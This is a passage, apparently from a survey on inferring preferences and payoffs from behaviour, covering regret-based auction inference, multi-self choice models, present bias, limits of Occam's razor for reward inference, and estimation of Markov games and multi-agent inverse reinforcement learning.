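| Quantal regret | 4.2 | 82% | 5.1 | 82% |

Guessing 33 coins for everybody, the average of the assigned values, without looking at the bids would give an error of 8.5 and be within 6 coins 60% of the time. Under GSP, the equilibrium methods did worse than this guess, and the lowest-regret method did about as well. Quantal regret clearly did better. Some of its advantage may come from pulling estimates towards the middle of the range that the analyst considers. But Nisan and Noti found that changing this range made little difference in 108 sessions of two-action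 games, where quantal regret also did best.

### Automated bidders

Regret-based inference should suit software better than people, since many learning algorithms guarantee low regret. It can also help with prediction. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020), Gali Noti and Vasilis Syrgkanis found that ordinary machine learning predicted advertisers' bids well while the market stayed the same. When conditions changed, it made large errors, and methods that used the clicks and costs of alternative bids did better. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) extends the approach to agents with several unknown values instead of one.

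Another approach is to assume that bidders learn with a particular algorithm. In *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*, Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi (2023) guess a distribution of values, simulate bidders who learn with a standard algorithm, compare the simulated bids with the observed ones, and adjust the guess until the two sets of bids match. This works even when the pricing rule is too complicated to calculate an equilibrium and advertisers see only their own results. They first tested the method on simulated bids from known distributions, then applied it to data from a large e-commerce site. The tests on simulated bids can't show how accurate the method is when real advertisers learn in some other way.

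*Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) assumes that players have low regret, without specifying which algorithm they use. If all players have low regret, the record of their joint actions approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. The paper uses a version in which players have private information. It estimates sellers' costs from prices in an online marketplace for used smartphones, and finds lower markups than on centralised platforms.

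Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weak restriction, though. Michal Feldman, Brendan Lucier and Noam Nisan showed in 2016 that when two bidders in a first-price auction both value the item at 1, and both know it, the seller may receive as little as 0.26 on average without either bidder having any regret. At a correlated equilibrium the seller would get at least 1. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026) studies what a seller can still count on from such bidders. Hartline points out that an analyst can narrow the set of values by assuming low swap regret, which means that bidders wouldn't have gained by replacing one of their bids with another every time they used it. This is a stronger assumption, and many common bidding algorithms don't satisfy it.

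Some algorithms don't have low regret in the ordinary sense. In the simulations of *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), bidders used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. With fixed values, the ratio of revenue to its equilibrium prediction averaged close to 1, but its standard deviation was 0.4, so an analyst who assumed equilibrium in a single market could be far off. Software may also pursue something other than profit. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) considers bidders who maximise their return on investment or on spending, which changes the payoff formula the analyst took as known.

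Hartline also reports that some kinds of pricing algorithms tend to keep prices above the competitive level. Each seller then has regret, because it could have earned more by undercutting the others if they hadn't reacted. An analyst who assumes low regret would attribute the high prices to high costs and so underestimate the sellers' markups.

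## One person modelled as several selves (from 2002)

The methods described so far give each player a single set of payoffs. But one person's choices can contradict each other in ways that random mistakes don't explain well. Some economists therefore model the person as several selves with different preferences, who produce the choices together. Inferring the selves' preferences is then similar to inferring those of household members, except that nobody can observe the selves separately or even count them.

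### Several rankings for one chooser

In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who picks chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes produces both choices. A ranking fits only if an option chosen from one menu is also chosen from every smaller menu that contains it, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) allows several rankings. The rankings explain the choices if, for every menu, at least one of them places the chosen option above all the others on that menu.

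Suppose the diner never picks frog's legs. Two rankings are then enough to explain the choices, one with steak first and chicken second, and one with those two reversed. The natural interpretation is that frog's legs on the menu are a sign of a good kitchen, where the diner trusts the steak. But the rankings "steak, chicken, frog's legs" and "frog's legs, chicken, steak" explain the same choices, even though the second implies that part of the diner likes frog's legs best.

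Two rankings can explain any pattern of choices among three options. There are 24 such patterns, each with one choice from every menu of two or three, and six of them need only one ranking. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are enough for any behaviour with N options. One way to build these rankings is to pick an option b that the person doesn't choose from the full menu and, for each other option, write a ranking with that option first and b second. If the person chooses something other than b from a menu, the ranking headed by that choice explains it. If the person chooses b, some other option must be missing from the menu, and b is the best one left in the ranking headed by the missing option.

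So a model with unlimited selves can fit any pattern of choices. A model with few selves is more informative, because almost all patterns need the full N − 1 rankings when N is large. But the number of rankings is a crude measure of simplicity. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows one simple rule, yet Kalai and colleagues show that explaining these choices takes four rankings if there are 16 wines.

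### Selves that vote

Instead of taking turns, the selves might all influence every choice. Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, treat them as voters whose votes have different weights. Suppose the diner's selves are as follows:

| Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Steak, chicken, frog's legs |
| 35% | Chicken, steak, frog's legs |
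| 25% | Frog's legs, chicken, steak |

If each self votes for its favourite available dish, steak wins when all three are on the menu. Without frog's legs, chicken wins by 60% to 40%. The reversal is ordinary vote splitting, because frog's legs take votes from chicken when both are available.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that knowing the voting rule typically doesn't make the model testable unless the analyst also limits the number of selves. The result concerns rules that can work differently on different menus. If the rule just added up the selves' fixed utilities, the total would be one ordinary utility function and reversals couldn't occur. The number of selves that guarantees an explanation rises in proportion to the number of times the person violates IIA. In an earlier working paper, Ambrus and Rozen (2012) found that five selves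 per violation are generally enough, under an extra assumption about the scale of the utilities.

Green and Hojman reach a similar conclusion for rules under which an option never loses by rising in some self's ranking. Almost any such rule can produce any pattern of choices, given suitable weights. With three options, a model with only two preferences, such as a selfish one and an altruistic one, can explain why adding an extreme option makes people choose the middle one, but not why someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

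### Welfare when the selves disagree

An analyst may be able to say something about what is good for a person without knowing which selves are real. Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, find all the sets of preferences that could explain the person's choices and use them to bound how much a change helps or harms the person. They count a change as an improvement if it is better according to all the preferences.

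This can be a very cautious standard. Bernheim (2008) points out in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that someone who always chooses x over y shows only that the preferences for x outweigh those for y. A minority of the person's preferences may favour y without ever changing the choice. The analyst can conclude that y isn't better according to every preference, but not that x is. Green and Hojman would reply that ordinary welfare economics claims more than choices can support, even for consistent people.

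Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options without modelling selves. Roughly, they count x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Steak and chicken are then both better than frog's legs for our diner, but neither is better than the other. This gives usable advice without a theory of the mind, but they don't try to find out what the person wants.

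### Selves at different times

A person's plans often conflict with what they do when the time comes. Economists model this as a game in which the person at each date is a separate player. In the most common version, the self in period k maximises

u_k + β·(δ·u_(k+1) + δ²·u_(k+2) + …),

where u_k is the utility of what happens in period k. The number δ is an ordinary discount factor, which shrinks utility a little more with each period of delay. Present bias is a β below 1, which shrinks everything that isn't happening now by the same extra factor. If β is 1, a person who ranks two future plans keeps the same ranking as the dates approach.

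Suppose someone needs a tooth filled by Wednesday, and the treatment gets more unpleasant with each day of waiting. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1:

| | Go on Monday | Go on Tuesday | Go on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on the day | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Cost as felt on Monday | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Cost as felt on Tuesday | – | 8 | 7 |

A naive person expects to stick to today's plan. On Monday they decide to go on Tuesday, but on Tuesday they put it off again, and they end up going on Wednesday, when the cost is highest. A sophisticated person predicts on Monday that they would put it off on Tuesday. They therefore compare a cost of 5 now with a felt cost of 7 on Wednesday, and go on Monday. The two people have the same payoffs and the same bias, and differ only in how they predict their own behaviour.

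Bernheim notes that a self's choices can't reveal how it feels about the past, because nothing it does can change the past. These feelings are part of the nonstrategic component of its payoff, but they can still affect whether a policy is good for all the selves.

### Separating bias from taste

A person who goes to the dentist on Wednesday may find that day most convenient, or may be naive about their bias and have put the visit off. A person who goes on Monday may be sophisticated or have no bias at all. The analyst can tell these cases apart by offering appointments in advance. Asked on Monday, someone who has Wednesday off will choose Wednesday, while a naive person will choose Tuesday and then want to postpone. A sophisticated person would pay up to 1 on Monday for a Tuesday appointment they can't cancel, because it replaces a cost of 5 with a felt cost of 4. An unbiased person would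 rather go on Monday, and a naive one sees no reason to pay for a commitment. The analyst needs to see a regular pattern, because a single change of mind may have another explanation, such as the tooth no longer hurting.

Most records contain no such offers. A person who refuses to give something up now for a benefit next year may be impatient or may not value the benefit much. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) that choices over time don't generally identify even an ordinary discount factor without further restrictions. An exclusion restriction can help, such as the assumption that some variable changes future payoffs but not present ones.

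For example, suppose a charge of 10 due in one month affects today's choice as much as a charge of 5.4 due now, and a charge of 10 due in two months affects it as much as 4.86 due now. Then βδ is 0.54 and βδ² is 0.486, so δ is 0.9 and β is 0.6. This assumes that people feel a charge when it falls due and that the charge doesn't alter their later choices. Hanming Fang and Yang Wang presented a theorem in 2015 that they claimed showed that exclusion restrictions generally identify present bias and naivety, but Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord later showed that the theorem doesn't establish this.

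Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, since the analyst must either assume a discount rate or fit one together with the reward. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that a fitted rate may be an artefact of the method, because people don't discount at a constant rate.

Knowing β and δ still doesn't determine what is good for the person. Bernheim lists several interpretations of the formula that predict the same choices:

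- The person's true aims include only δ, and an irrational pull towards the present makes them undervalue the future. Waiting until Wednesday is then a costly mistake.
- The person truly discounts by βδ each period, and anxiety makes them exaggerate distant events. On Monday the true costs of the three days are then 5, 4 and 3.5, so Wednesday is best.
- A patient "planner" bargains with a "doer" who cares only about the present, and β is the planner's bargaining weight. These could even be two spouses.

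Testing the formula against choices cannot decide between these interpretations, and choices cannot show which date's self should have the final say. Bernheim and Rangel describe a dispute between people who trust decisions made in advance, away from temptation, and people who think we appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, treat this as a question of which self has normative authority.

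### Inferring preferences from biased plans

If the analyst specifies the possible biases, a computer can infer them together with the preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this by Bayesian inference. They assign a prior probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs, bias and randomness, then give more weight to combinations that make the observed actions likely. In their model, choices follow the logit formula, and an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures how strongly the person discounts.

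In one example, people walk across a grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and stops there instead. Under the model, she is either naive or choosing very erratically. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passes the shop. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, as a sophisticated person would. But if a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been heading there instead, not knowing it was closed.

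In one example, a person eats donuts twice and goes to the café once. An analyst using a model without present bias would infer that this person prefers donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues instead gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, and a higher one if the analyst starts out thinking erratic behaviour is less likely.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's explanations with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's, after two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café. They rated several explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice yielded to temptation and that Beth avoided it. So the model interprets these stories much as people do. The experiment can't show that this interpretation is right, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no true preferences to check it against.

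### Why simplicity doesn't separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer without a list of possible biases. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. They suppose an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and wants to recover both parts.

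Any reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. In particular, three strange explanations are always available:

- The person wants nothing, and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

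More observations don't help, because all of these already predict everything the person would do. Even confining Column to the harbour would no longer show whether Row was a friend or a fugitive, because a fugitive who plans perversely behaves like a friend in every experiment. Whatever someone does on the person's behalf, their regret would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

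Scientists usually deal with such excess by preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Their argument against relying on it runs as follows:

1. A program that outputs a planner and a reward needs only a short extra instruction, to apply one to the other, in order to output the behaviour. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
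2. Each of the three strange explanations takes only a short instruction to construct from the behaviour. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A sensible explanation also has to distinguish what the person wants from their mistakes, which the behaviour alone doesn't do. It is therefore likely to be more complex.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner seek what it previously avoided, takes another short instruction. So the exact opposite of the sensible explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

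The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The argument therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, and nobody has settled which languages those are. Still, it is hard to see why a reasonable language would need much code to express a minus sign, so the sign reversal seems difficult to avoid.

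Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Asking the person what they want also requires an assumption, because speech is behaviour too, and a perverse planner could make someone systematically misreport their aims.

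Another option is to learn the planner where the reward is known. Rohin Shah and colleagues explored both this and the assumption that people are close to rational in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). For example, an analyst could use the overbidding in Nisan and Noti's advertising experiment to correct estimates from other auctions. The correction works only if people wanted the coins they were playing for and have the same bias elsewhere. A more ambitious idea is to treat biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely hard and wrongly assumes that people share evolution's goals.

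Bernheim accepts that evidence from the brain can isolate separate motivational systems, but doubts that it can show which of them are preferences and which are interference. Assuming that people mostly pursue what they want rules out the perverse planner, but doesn't show whether the dentist's patient was too impatient on Tuesday or too anxious on Monday.

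## Games that unfold over time (from 2007)

In the dentist example, each day's choice changed the situation the next day's self faced. Most games between different people are like this too. An airline that starts flying a route this quarter already has crews and gates there next quarter, and its rivals respond to that. To infer what the airline wants, an analyst has to account for what it expects to happen later.

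The standard model is a Markov game. In each period the game is in some state x, such as high demand on a route that one airline serves. A player chooses an action a while the others choose b, and receives a payoff u(x, a, b). The game then moves to a new state x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a, b), called the law of motion. Players maximise the sum of their payoffs over time, discounted by a factor δ per period. If every player's policy, which can now be random, is a best response to the others' in every state, the policies form a Markov-perfect equilibrium.

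### Present payoffs and continuation values

In state x, action a is worth

v(x, a) = Σ_b q(b | x)·[u(x, a, b) + δ·Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a, b)·V(x′)],

where q(b | x) is the probability that the others choose b, and V(x′) is what the player expects to earn from state x′ onwards. The part containing V is the continuation value. Choices depend on the total, so they don't directly reveal u. An airline that stays on a route may be making money there, or it may be losing money and hoping that a rival will give up.

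One ambiguity is always present. Pick any number h(x) for each state, and add

h(x) − δ·Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a, b)·h(x′)

to the player's payoff. The player now gets an extra h(x) for being in state x, whatever they do, and loses the discounted h of the state they move to. But they get that amount back in the next period, so everything cancels except the h of the state they started in. Every policy improves by the same amount, and the player's behaviour doesn't change, whatever the rivals do. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this for a single agent in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

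For example, suppose a shop is either open or closed, and each quarter its owner decides which it will be next quarter. If δ is 0.9, owners with the following payoffs behave identically:

| Decision | Owner A | Owner B |
|---|---|---|
| Open a closed shop | −9 | 0 |
| Leave a closed shop closed | 0 | 0 |
| Keep an open shop open | 3 | 2 |
| Close an open shop | 0 | −10 |

Owner B's payoffs are owner A's plus the shift, with h equal to 0 for a closed shop and −10 for an open one. Opening a shop and closing it a quarter later is worth −9 to both, because B's cost of 10 comes a quarter later and is discounted to 9. Opening a shop and keeping it open forever is worth 18 to both.

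Some predictions don't depend on which owner is the real one. A grant of 5 for opening a shop adds the same amount to both columns, so both owners respond the same way. But if the government offers to pay half of the opening costs, the predictions differ, because only A has any costs to claim. They also differ if the law of motion changes. Suppose floods start closing half of all open shops each quarter, at no closing cost to the owner. A would no longer open a shop, because a few quarters of profit wouldn't justify paying 9, but B still would.

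By watching play over time, the analyst can also learn things that a single round can't reveal, such as whether Row benefits from Column's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If Row can do something today that makes Column more likely to cooperate tomorrow, Row will want to do it in the original game and avoid it in the strategically equivalent one. The nonstrategic component of Row's payoff can therefore affect Row's behaviour, as long as Row can influence the state and Column's policy depends on that state.

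### Estimating payoffs in two steps

One way to estimate a Markov game is to guess the payoffs, solve for the equilibrium, compare it with the data and try again. Solving the game for every guess is slow, and the game may have several equilibria. In *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993), Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut for a single decision-maker, which works because people's choice frequencies contain information about how much they value the future.

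Suppose owners open 10% of closed shops each quarter and close 5% of open ones. Assume that they choose by the logit formula with λ = 1, that δ is 0.9, and that closing a shop costs nothing. Under the logit formula, someone forced to take an action they would choose with probability p loses ln(1/p) on average. An owner forced to close an open shop would therefore lose ln(1/0.05), or 3.0, and an owner forced to leave a closed shop closed would lose ln(1/0.9), or 0.1. Both would then have a closed shop and the same prospects, so an open shop must be worth 2.9 more than a closed one, or 2.6 after a quarter's discounting.

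Subtracting the future gain gives the present payoffs. Owners of closed shops behave as if opening were worth ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2 compared with staying closed. Since opening brings a future gain of 2.6, it must cost 4.8 now. Owners of open shops behave as if staying open were worth ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 more than closing. The future gain accounts for 2.6 of this, so they must be making about 0.3 a quarter. But if closing costs 5.3, the same frequencies imply that opening is free and that open shops lose about 0.2 a quarter, staying open mainly to avoid the cost of closing. The shortcut makes the computation easy, but the analyst must still assume the value of one of the payoffs.

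Several economists extended this idea to games in 2007. Their methods first estimate every player's policy and the law of motion from the data, then find payoffs for which each player's policy is a best response to the others' estimated policies. The analyst never has to solve the game or choose among its equilibria, because the data show how the rivals behave. But this works only if the players in every market in the data play the same equilibrium. If rivals enter aggressively in half of the markets and cautiously in the rest, the average of the two policies may not match how anybody plays.

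Patrick Bajari, Lanier Benkard and Jonathan Levin carry out the second step by simulation in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition* (2007). They simulate many possible futures under the estimated policies, then repeat this with one firm's policy slightly changed, for example so that the firm always invests a little more. They look for payoffs under which these changes don't make the firm better off, much as the regret-based methods do for alternative bids in auctions. If the payoff is a weighted sum of known features, they only need to run the simulations once, because changing the weights doesn't change the simulated futures.

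Two-step methods estimate policies poorly in states that rarely occur, and these errors carry over to the payoffs. In *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (2007), Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira address this by repeating the estimation. After estimating the payoffs, they compute how players with those payoffs would respond to one another, use the result as an improved estimate of the policies, and estimate the payoffs again. They apply the method to retailers in Chile. Martin Pesendorfer and Philipp Schmidt-Dengler later showed that it can converge to the wrong payoffs if the equilibrium is unstable, meaning that small departures from it grow as the players respond to one another.

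### Rewards that create new equilibria

Machine-learning researchers came to the same problem by extending inverse reinforcement learning to several agents, first in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010) by Sriraam Natarajan and colleagues. Freihaut and Ramponi write in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this work assumes a central controller coordinates the agents, so it doesn't cover agents who compete. Later work covered zero-sum games, and then games in which the agents' interests only partly conflict.

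In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon developed a method for large games that uses the logit model of mistakes. Neural networks play the game in the agents' place, while a classifier for each agent learns to distinguish the networks' actions from the observed ones. The classifier's score is used as a reward to train the networks, and the process repeats until the classifier can no longer distinguish the two. The score includes a separate function, corresponding to h, that is meant to absorb the shifts and leave the underlying reward. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, note that such methods work in high-dimensional settings but that the rewards remain ambiguous. Their method instead infers the shared rule that turns everybody's actions into payoffs.

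Freihaut and Ramponi show that this ambiguity can be harmful. If nobody randomises in the observed equilibrium, a player's reward can be anything where someone else departs from the observed policy. Where everyone else follows it, the reward must equal the shift from earlier, which is V(x) minus the discounted expected V of the next state, with a penalty of zero or more subtracted if the player departs from the observed action.

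Their example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Suppose we see both hunt stag. These fitted payoffs, which come from Freihaut and Ramponi, explain that choice as well as the true ones do:

| First hunter, second hunter | True payoffs | Fitted payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
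| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |

With the fitted payoffs, it is also an equilibrium for the first hunter to hunt stag and the second to hunt hare. The first would get −10 instead of −1 by switching, and the second gets 2 either way. Someone advising the hunters from these payoffs might recommend this outcome. In the true game, both would get nothing, and the second hunter could gain 3 by ignoring the advice. Freihaut and Ramponi propose judging inferred rewards by the most that any player could gain in the true game by departing from the recommended policies.

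The new equilibrium depends on a tie in the second hunter's payoffs, but ruling out ties wouldn't solve the problem. For a single agent, requiring the observed policy to be strictly better than every alternative makes it the only optimal policy. In a game, this requirement compares the observed outcome only with outcomes where one player deviates. The fitted payoffs could still give each hunter 10 when both hunt hare, and an adviser using those payoffs would steer them from an outcome actually worth 3 to one worth 1.

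Freihaut and Ramponi consider several ways to prevent this. One is to accept only rewards that make all of the true game's equilibria into equilibria, but that requires knowing all of them, and even finding one can be intractable. Another is to use players who make mistakes. Suppose the hunters hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time, and the analyst knows that their λ values are 0.5 and 1 and that they have the same payoffs. Let g be the gain from hunting stag when the other does, and k the gain from hunting hare when the other does. The logit formula gives

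0.89g − 0.11k = 2.53,

0.78g − 0.22k = 2.09,

so g is about 3 and k is about 1, as in the true game. The misleading payoffs no longer fit.

This result depends largely on assuming that the hunters have the same payoffs. Without that assumption, there is only one equation for each hunter's two unknowns, and the first hunter could have a g of 2.7 and a k of −1, which would make stag the better choice in every case. Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on earlier work according to which a game has only one equilibrium when players make mistakes. The battle of the sexes showed that there can be more than one if the players make few mistakes.

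In zero-sum games, the rewards can be identified up to a constant if each reward is the sum of a term for one player's action and a term for the other's. Players with such rewards can affect each other's choices only by changing the state. This condition excludes anyone who wants to meet or avoid someone, like the people in the harbour example.

The data requirements are also large. The bounds on the number of samples grow with the number of joint actions, which is 1,024 in each state for ten players with two actions each. For players who make mistakes, the bound also grows with the fourth power of 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest action, so it becomes 10,000 times larger if that action becomes ten times rarer.

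Some methods look for rewards that explain the observed behaviour, without trying to recover the true ones. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, look for payoffs together with an equilibrium that reproduces the observed play on average. They treat the search as a game in which one player picks payoffs to make the observed behaviour look rational and the other picks deviations to make it look irrational. They can solve this game for a large class of Markov games in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Their method predicted Spanish electricity prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, but as we saw with quantal response, good predictions are weak evidence that the payoffs are right. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for studying social behaviour, looks for rewards that make each agent's observed actions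 more likely than the alternatives, given what the agent expects of the others.

### Learning only what affects decisions

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, set a goal between these two. They study Stackelberg games, in which the leader might be a ranger and the follower a poacher. The learned reward should lead to nearly the same responses as the poacher's true reward, even if the two differ. A patrol designed for the learned reward would then work almost as well against the real poacher as the best possible patrol.

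Watching the poacher's response to a single patrol policy may not be enough for this. Suppose the ranger patrols each of two sites half the time, and the poacher visits each site half the time. The poacher may gain 1 at an unguarded site and lose 1 at a guarded one, or may not care about the ranger at all. In either case the sites are equally attractive on average, so even a long record of visits doesn't show whether guarding one site all the time would drive the poacher to the other. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, for any fixed leader policy, no method can guarantee a small loss with probability above one half, even with unlimited data.

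Their solution is for the leader to experiment. Like Liao and colleagues, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the follower uses the logit formula with a known λ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Try a range of patrols to get a rough estimate of the weights.
2. Use the estimate to find the patrol whose outcome should be most informative about the weights that are still uncertain.
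3. Carry out that patrol, record where the poacher goes, and update the estimate.
4. Repeat, then choose the best patrol for the final estimate.

With d features and K observations, the leader's expected loss shrinks about as fast as √(d/K). Bergerault and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat this rate in the hardest games. But their guarantee requires an initial round of patrols whose length grows exponentially with λ and with the size of the rewards. Wu and colleagues had the same difficulty with highly rational followers.

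They tested the algorithm on a simulated anti-poaching task, with 50 random runs for each setting. It did about as well as or better than every alternative, including choosing patrols at random and learning from examples of equilibrium play. The simulated poachers followed the logit formula, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on real ones. The work also covers only repeated one-shot games. In a Markov game, the leader would also have to work out how to reach informative states, which Bergerault and colleagues leave as an open problem.

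### Inferring drivers' costs

A self-driving car must estimate what other drivers want, because whether it can safely change lanes depends on whether the car behind will brake. Its sensors are imperfect, and it has little room to experiment on those drivers. Robotics researchers call this problem an inverse dynamic game. The states are positions and speeds, which vary continuously, and each driver minimises a cost function that depends on speed, acceleration and closeness to other cars.

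Many earlier methods required a complete record of every car's motion and controls, and looked for costs that made this record come as close as possible to satisfying the conditions for an equilibrium. *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the costs and the cars' true paths together. The estimated paths have to satisfy the equilibrium conditions exactly and match the noisy measurements as closely as possible. The method can therefore fill in moments that the sensors missed and extend the paths into the future to predict what the drivers will do next.

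One of their scenarios is a highway with five cars. A driver who wants to keep up their speed has to overtake slower cars, but moving out would force a faster car behind to brake. In simulated traffic, Peters and colleagues recovered drivers' preferred speeds and how they avoided collisions. The estimates closely matched the true costs and were consistently better than those of existing methods. Real drivers may be harder to model, particularly because the method assumes that each player commits to a whole sequence of steering and braking in advance. (A car can partly make up for this by repeating the calculation as new measurements arrive.)

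### How rivals hide payoffs

The driving model has only a few unknown costs. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) ask what data an analyst would need to infer payoffs under much weaker restrictions. They assume the analyst knows δ and the distribution of the players' private reasons for choosing, as in the logit model. They find that the data can fail to determine a firm's payoffs for two separate reasons.

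One is the shift described above. It cancels for every combination of actions, so seeing the firm face different rival policies doesn't help if the law of motion stays the same. Seeing the firm under a different law of motion does help, because the shift that cancels under the old law generally doesn't cancel under the new one.

The other reason is that choices reveal only an average over what the rival might do. A firm that earns 4 when its rival is out and 0 when it is in looks just like a firm that always earns 2, if the rival is in half the time. Seeing different rival policies can separate these cases, but different laws of motion can't always make up for seeing too few. Suppose an airline has either a large or a small fleet, and consider adding these amounts to its payoff, whatever it does itself:

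| | Rival out | Rival in |
|---|---|---|
| Large fleet | −6 | 4 |
| Small fleet | −1 | 4 |

Suppose we see the rival follow two policies. Under the first, it enters 60% of the time when the airline's fleet is large and 20% when it is small, and the extra payoff averages 0 with either fleet. Under the second, it enters 80% of the time when the fleet is large and 60% when it is small, and the extra payoff averages 2 with either fleet. The airline's action doesn't affect its current extra payoff, and neither fleet size leads to a higher one later, so its behaviour doesn't change. This is true however quickly fleets can grow, so changing the law of motion wouldn't reveal the extra payoff. But under a third policy, where the rival enters half the time with either fleet, the extra payoff averages −1 with a large fleet and 1.5 with a small one, which gives the airline a reason to buy fewer planes.

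A count of unknowns shows how many different rival policies the analyst needs. Let M be the number of states, and let K be how many numbers it takes to describe the way rivals' actions affect the payoff, for a given state and own action. A hidden payoff like the one in the table consists of MK numbers. Each rival policy requires the averages in the M states to be equal, which gives M − 1 equations. With E policies, at least MK − E(M − 1) dimensions of hidden payoffs remain. Adding the same constant everywhere never affects behaviour, so the best we can hope for is that only this one dimension remains. That requires at least

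⌈(MK − 1)/(M − 1)⌉

policies, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the airline example M and K are both 2, so there are four numbers and one equation per policy, and the analyst needs (4 − 1)/1 = 3 policies.

If the airline also has two possible actions, it has eight payoffs in all. In Liu and Lin's calculations, three rival policies and one law of motion determine six independent combinations of these payoffs. Adding a second law of motion determines a seventh, leaving only the constant undetermined.

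They prove that two laws of motion and this number of policies can always be enough, if the analyst finds suitable ones. If the analyst restricts how rivals affect payoffs, a single law of motion can do, though possibly with more policies. Such restrictions also reduce K. For five rivals that each enter or stay out, and at least K states, the numbers are as follows:

| Assumption about rivals | K | Policies needed |
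|---|---|---|
| They don't affect the payoff | 1 | 1 |
| Each one has the same effect | 2 | 3 |
| Each one has its own effect | 6 | 7 |
| Any combination can have its own effect | 32 | 33 |

The firm's own payoffs must stay the same across the markets or periods that the analyst compares. Otherwise, a change in its behaviour may have nothing to do with the rivals.

### Identified but not measurable

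Three policies for the rival can satisfy the count even if they are almost the same, such as entering with probability 0.500, 0.501 or 0.502. They would be enough with unlimited data, but identification does not determine how much data the analyst needs in practice.

Suppose a firm earns r when its rival is in the market and s when the rival is out. If the rival enters 50% of the time in one place and 51% in another, the firm's average payoffs in the two places differ by only 0.01·(r − s). An analyst who knows each average to within 0.05 therefore knows r − s only to within 10. If the gap between the rival's entry rates were ten times smaller, the estimate would be ten times less precise, and it would take about 100 times as much data to restore the precision.

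The problem is worse if the payoff depends on what two rivals do together. Liu and Lin assume that rivals' private reasons are independent, so their actions are also independent within each state. If each rival's probability of entering changes by 0.1, the part of the payoff that depends only on the combination of their actions changes by an amount proportional to 0.1 × 0.1. Making the policies ten times more similar therefore requires about 10,000 times as much data. Liu and Lin prove that adding more laws of motion or more policies from the same narrow range cannot avoid this.

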